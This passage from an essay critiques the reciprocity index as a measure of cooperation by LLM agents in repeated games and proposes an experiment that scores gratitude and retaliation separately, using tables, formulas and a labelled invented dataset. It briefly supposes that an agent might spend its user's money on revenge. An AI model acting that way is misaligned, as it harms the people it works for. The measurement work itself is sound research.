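Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and 20% after its partner defects. Its reciprocity index, the difference between those rates, is 60 points. If it cooperates 75% of the time with a partner who hasn't acted yet, kindness raises its cooperation by 5 points and unkindness lowers it by 55. If it cooperates 25% of the time with such a partner, the index is still 60, but kindness raises its cooperation by 55 points and unkindness lowers it by 5.

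The first round of a game provides a rough baseline, because the partner hasn't acted yet. Affonso reports first-round cooperation for nine models, including these four:

| Model | First round | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.4 |

None of the nine models cooperated noticeably more after a partner cooperated than in the first round, so there is no sign that they reward kindness. Measured from this first-round baseline, their reciprocity scores come almost entirely from cooperating less after a partner defected.

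The first round isn't entirely neutral, though. An agent has the most to gain from encouraging its partner when nine rounds remain, and an agent that starts at 100% cooperation can't cooperate more later. A single decision with no later rounds would be a better baseline.

### Scores that don't reflect a response

An agent can also get a high score without responding to its partner. For example, an agent might cooperate in the first five rounds and defect in the last five, whatever its partner does. If the partner copies the agent's last move, it cooperates in rounds 1 to 6 and defects afterwards. The agent then cooperates after four of the partner's six cooperative moves and after none of its defections, which gives the agent an index of 67 even though only the partner was responding to the other's moves.

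Combining different games can have a similar effect. Suppose a model cooperates in 80% of rounds in an easy game and 20% in a hard one, regardless of what its partners do, and its partners behave the same way. If half the rounds come from each game, the model's combined reciprocation rate is 68% and its forgiveness rate 32%. Its index is 36, even though it would be zero in either game alone.

Scripted partners avoid the first problem if they make the same moves whatever the agent does. The frontier Claude models always cooperated with a script that always cooperated and cooperated much less with one that always defected, so their high scores reflect a real response.

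Statistics can also separate a model's response to its partner's last move from its tendency to repeat its own. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. They compared how often each model cooperated after each of the four combinations of its own last move and its partner's. The table gives the effect of the partner's last move, which they call reciprocity, and the effect of the model's own last move, both in percentage points.

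| Model | Effect of partner's last move | Effect of own last move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 |

In all five models, the model's own last move mattered more than its partner's, though only slightly in Claude Haiku 4.5. Han and colleagues also warn about a common shortcut that uses only the rounds after the two players made different moves. A reciprocal agent should cooperate more after it defected and its partner cooperated than after the reverse, but an agent that tends to repeat its own last move will do the opposite. By this measure, Grok would look anti-reciprocal by about 50 points, even though its partner's cooperation made it more cooperative.

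Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 24 here and 63 on Affonso's index. Removing the effect of the model's own last move probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also used different opponents and instructions. Even multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which doesn't change the incentives, made Grok's overall cooperation vary from 27% to 91%.

The effect of the partner's last move measures responsiveness better than the index does, but it still combines positive and negative reciprocity. A model that normally cooperates half the time would score 24 if it cooperated 74% of the time after its partner cooperated and 50% after its partner defected, but also if those rates were 50% and 26%.

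### Averages that cancel out

Researchers can lose the same information when they average questionnaire answers about rewarding and punishing. For example, a population might be split equally among people who only reward, only punish, do both, or do neither. Everyone's life satisfaction starts at 7 out of 10, and being a rewarder adds a point while being a punisher subtracts one.

| | Positive score | Negative score | Average | Life satisfaction |
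|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rewards | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Only punishes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Does both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

People with an average score of 0, 0.5 or 1 all have a mean satisfaction of 7. A researcher who had only the average would conclude that reciprocity is unrelated to satisfaction, even though the two separate scores predict it perfectly.

The German panel comes close to this pattern, since its two scores had almost equal and opposite links with life satisfaction (+0.15 and −0.14 points). If the scores are uncorrelated and a researcher averages them with equal weight, a rise of one standard deviation in the average is associated with only 0.007 points more satisfaction. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise, but the average would still hide the two opposite links.

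The reciprocity index has the same weakness, because it is also a sum. How often an agent defects after a defection, P(D|D), is 100% minus its forgiveness rate, so

reciprocity index = P(C|C) + P(D|D) − 100%

If returning cooperation wins an agent repeat customers and returning defection loses them, the index could be useless for predicting how many it keeps.

### One response to kindness and unkindness

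Some models of behaviour build in a single response from the start. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time, and suggest using the model to design AI agents. They list positive and negative reciprocity as separate types of behaviour, but calculate both with one formula. In simplified form, an actor's response is

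trust × sensitivity × tanh(κx)

where x is how far the partner's cooperation is above or below its recent average. The tanh function keeps the response to extreme behaviour within limits, and κ determines how quickly the response grows. With κ at 1, tanh(κx) is 0.197 when the partner cooperates 0.2 more than usual and −0.197 when it cooperates 0.2 less. Since sensitivity is also the same for both, the formula can't represent somebody like Ana or Boris.

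Trust falls three times as fast after bad behaviour as it rises after good, but it multiplies both gratitude and retaliation. If a betrayal halves an actor's trust, the actor becomes half as grateful for later kindness and half as ready to retaliate against another betrayal.

Pant and Yu tested the model on the history of Apple's App Store. It scored 43 out of 51 on their own checklist but got no points for the size of the responses when relations between Apple and app developers deteriorated. They suspect that the tanh function levels off too early. Another possibility is that developers react more strongly to bad treatment than to good. A symmetrical formula can't reproduce this without also exaggerating their gratitude. Pant and Yu acknowledge that some cultures may have stronger positive and weaker negative reciprocity than others, but the model would need a separate sensitivity for each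 to represent this.

### When one score is enough

A single score is short and easy to rank, and sometimes it is exactly what a researcher needs. Suppose cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $3. If the agent reacts only to its partner's last move, a partner who cooperates now loses $1 and raises the agent's chance of cooperating next round by the index. Cooperating therefore pays if

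3 × index > 1

so the index has to be above one-third. The two agents that tied at 60 give their partners exactly the same incentive to cooperate, and no other information about them matters for this question. If Affonso's rates carried over to this game, 17 of the 25 models would make cooperation worthwhile for their partners.

One score is also enough to check whether an agent responds to its partner at all, provided the partner follows a fixed script. A developer could use it to compare two versions of a model, since a drop from 60 to 10 would show that something had changed. But the score could stay the same even if the model had changed, because the model could become both less forgiving and less likely to return kindness, and the two changes could cancel out.

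The index is not enough to predict how copies of an agent will get along, or whether an agent will spend its user's money on revenge. Reporting the two rates separately would make the first prediction possible with no extra work, since researchers have to calculate them anyway. Predicting whether an agent will spend money on revenge requires a different experiment.

### Measuring the two dispositions separately

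Such an experiment has to let agents give up some of their own payoff both to reward and to punish. The public goods game in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) is a partial model because it has a separate punishment stage. However, its prompt includes an instruction to consider whether punishment is a worthwhile way to enforce cooperation, which encourages agents to think about later gains. A test of negative reciprocity should omit that instruction and end the game after the agent's decision.

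Suppose an agent and its partner start with 100 points each, and one of five things happens:

- the partner deliberately gives the agent 30 points
- a random draw moves 30 points from the partner to the agent
- nothing happens
- a random draw moves 30 points from the agent to the partner
- the partner deliberately takes 30 points from the agent

The agent can then give up some of its own points to add 30 points to the partner's total, give up the same amount to remove 30, or do nothing. The amount is 5, 10 or 15 points. The agent should have all three options in every situation, because some agents punish the wrong people, as some of Teo's models did even before they had any history to react to.

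The random draws do the same job as the dice in the moonlighting game. Subtracting the response to a draw from the response to the matching deliberate act leaves the response to the partner's intention:

- positive score = rewards after a deliberate gift − rewards after a lucky gain
- negative score = punishments after a deliberate taking − punishments after an unlucky loss

Each score has its own comparison group, so a chance error in one doesn't affect the other. The agent's behavior when nothing happens shows how generous or hostile it is in general, but isn't part of either score.

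Researchers should also test each situation with different wordings. Teo described the same costly sanction as a deduction, a fee, points and a punishment, and found that the wording didn't explain why models chose the wrong targets. With 20 wordings and ten runs of each wording at each price, the experiment has 600 runs per situation and 3,000 in total.

Here are some invented results for an agent that buys supplies for a company:

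| What happened | Paid to reward | Paid to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gave 30 points | 62% | 1% |
| Lucky gain of 30 points | 40% | 1% |
| Nothing | 30% | 2% |
| Unlucky loss of 30 points | 12% | 6% |
| Partner took 30 points | 4% | 18% |

The agent's positive score is 62 − 40 = 22 points, and its negative score is 18 − 6 = 12. It rewarded 62% of partners who gave it something, but it also rewarded 30% of those who had done nothing. A gift therefore raised the reward rate by 32 points, and 10 of those points came from the gain itself rather than the partner's intention.

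The two scores average 17. An agent with a positive score of 2 and a negative score of 32 would have the same average, but the company would probably not want it to deal with a supplier who had just delivered late.

Each score also needs a margin of error. Runs with the same wording tend to give similar results, so the researchers should calculate a score for each of the 20 wordings and see how much those scores vary. The 95% margin of error is then about

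2.09 × standard deviation across wordings / √20

Suppose the positive score is fairly consistent across wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its margin of error is 7, so the true score is probably between 15 and 29. The negative score varies much more, because the agent nearly always punished deliberate taking in three wordings and hardly ever in the other 17. Its standard deviation is 35, so its margin of error is 16 and the true score could be anywhere from −4 to 28.

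The researchers can therefore conclude that this agent repays kindness, but they can't tell whether it retaliates. They also can't conclude that it is more grateful than vengeful, because the two scores differ by only 10 points, with a margin of error of about 17. If they had treated all 600 runs per situation as independent, they would have reported a negative reciprocity score of 12 with a margin of error of 4. Running the same 20 wordings more often wouldn't help much. They would need about 80 wordings to halve the margin of error on the negative reciprocity score. They should also find out what the three wordings that provoked punishment have in common.
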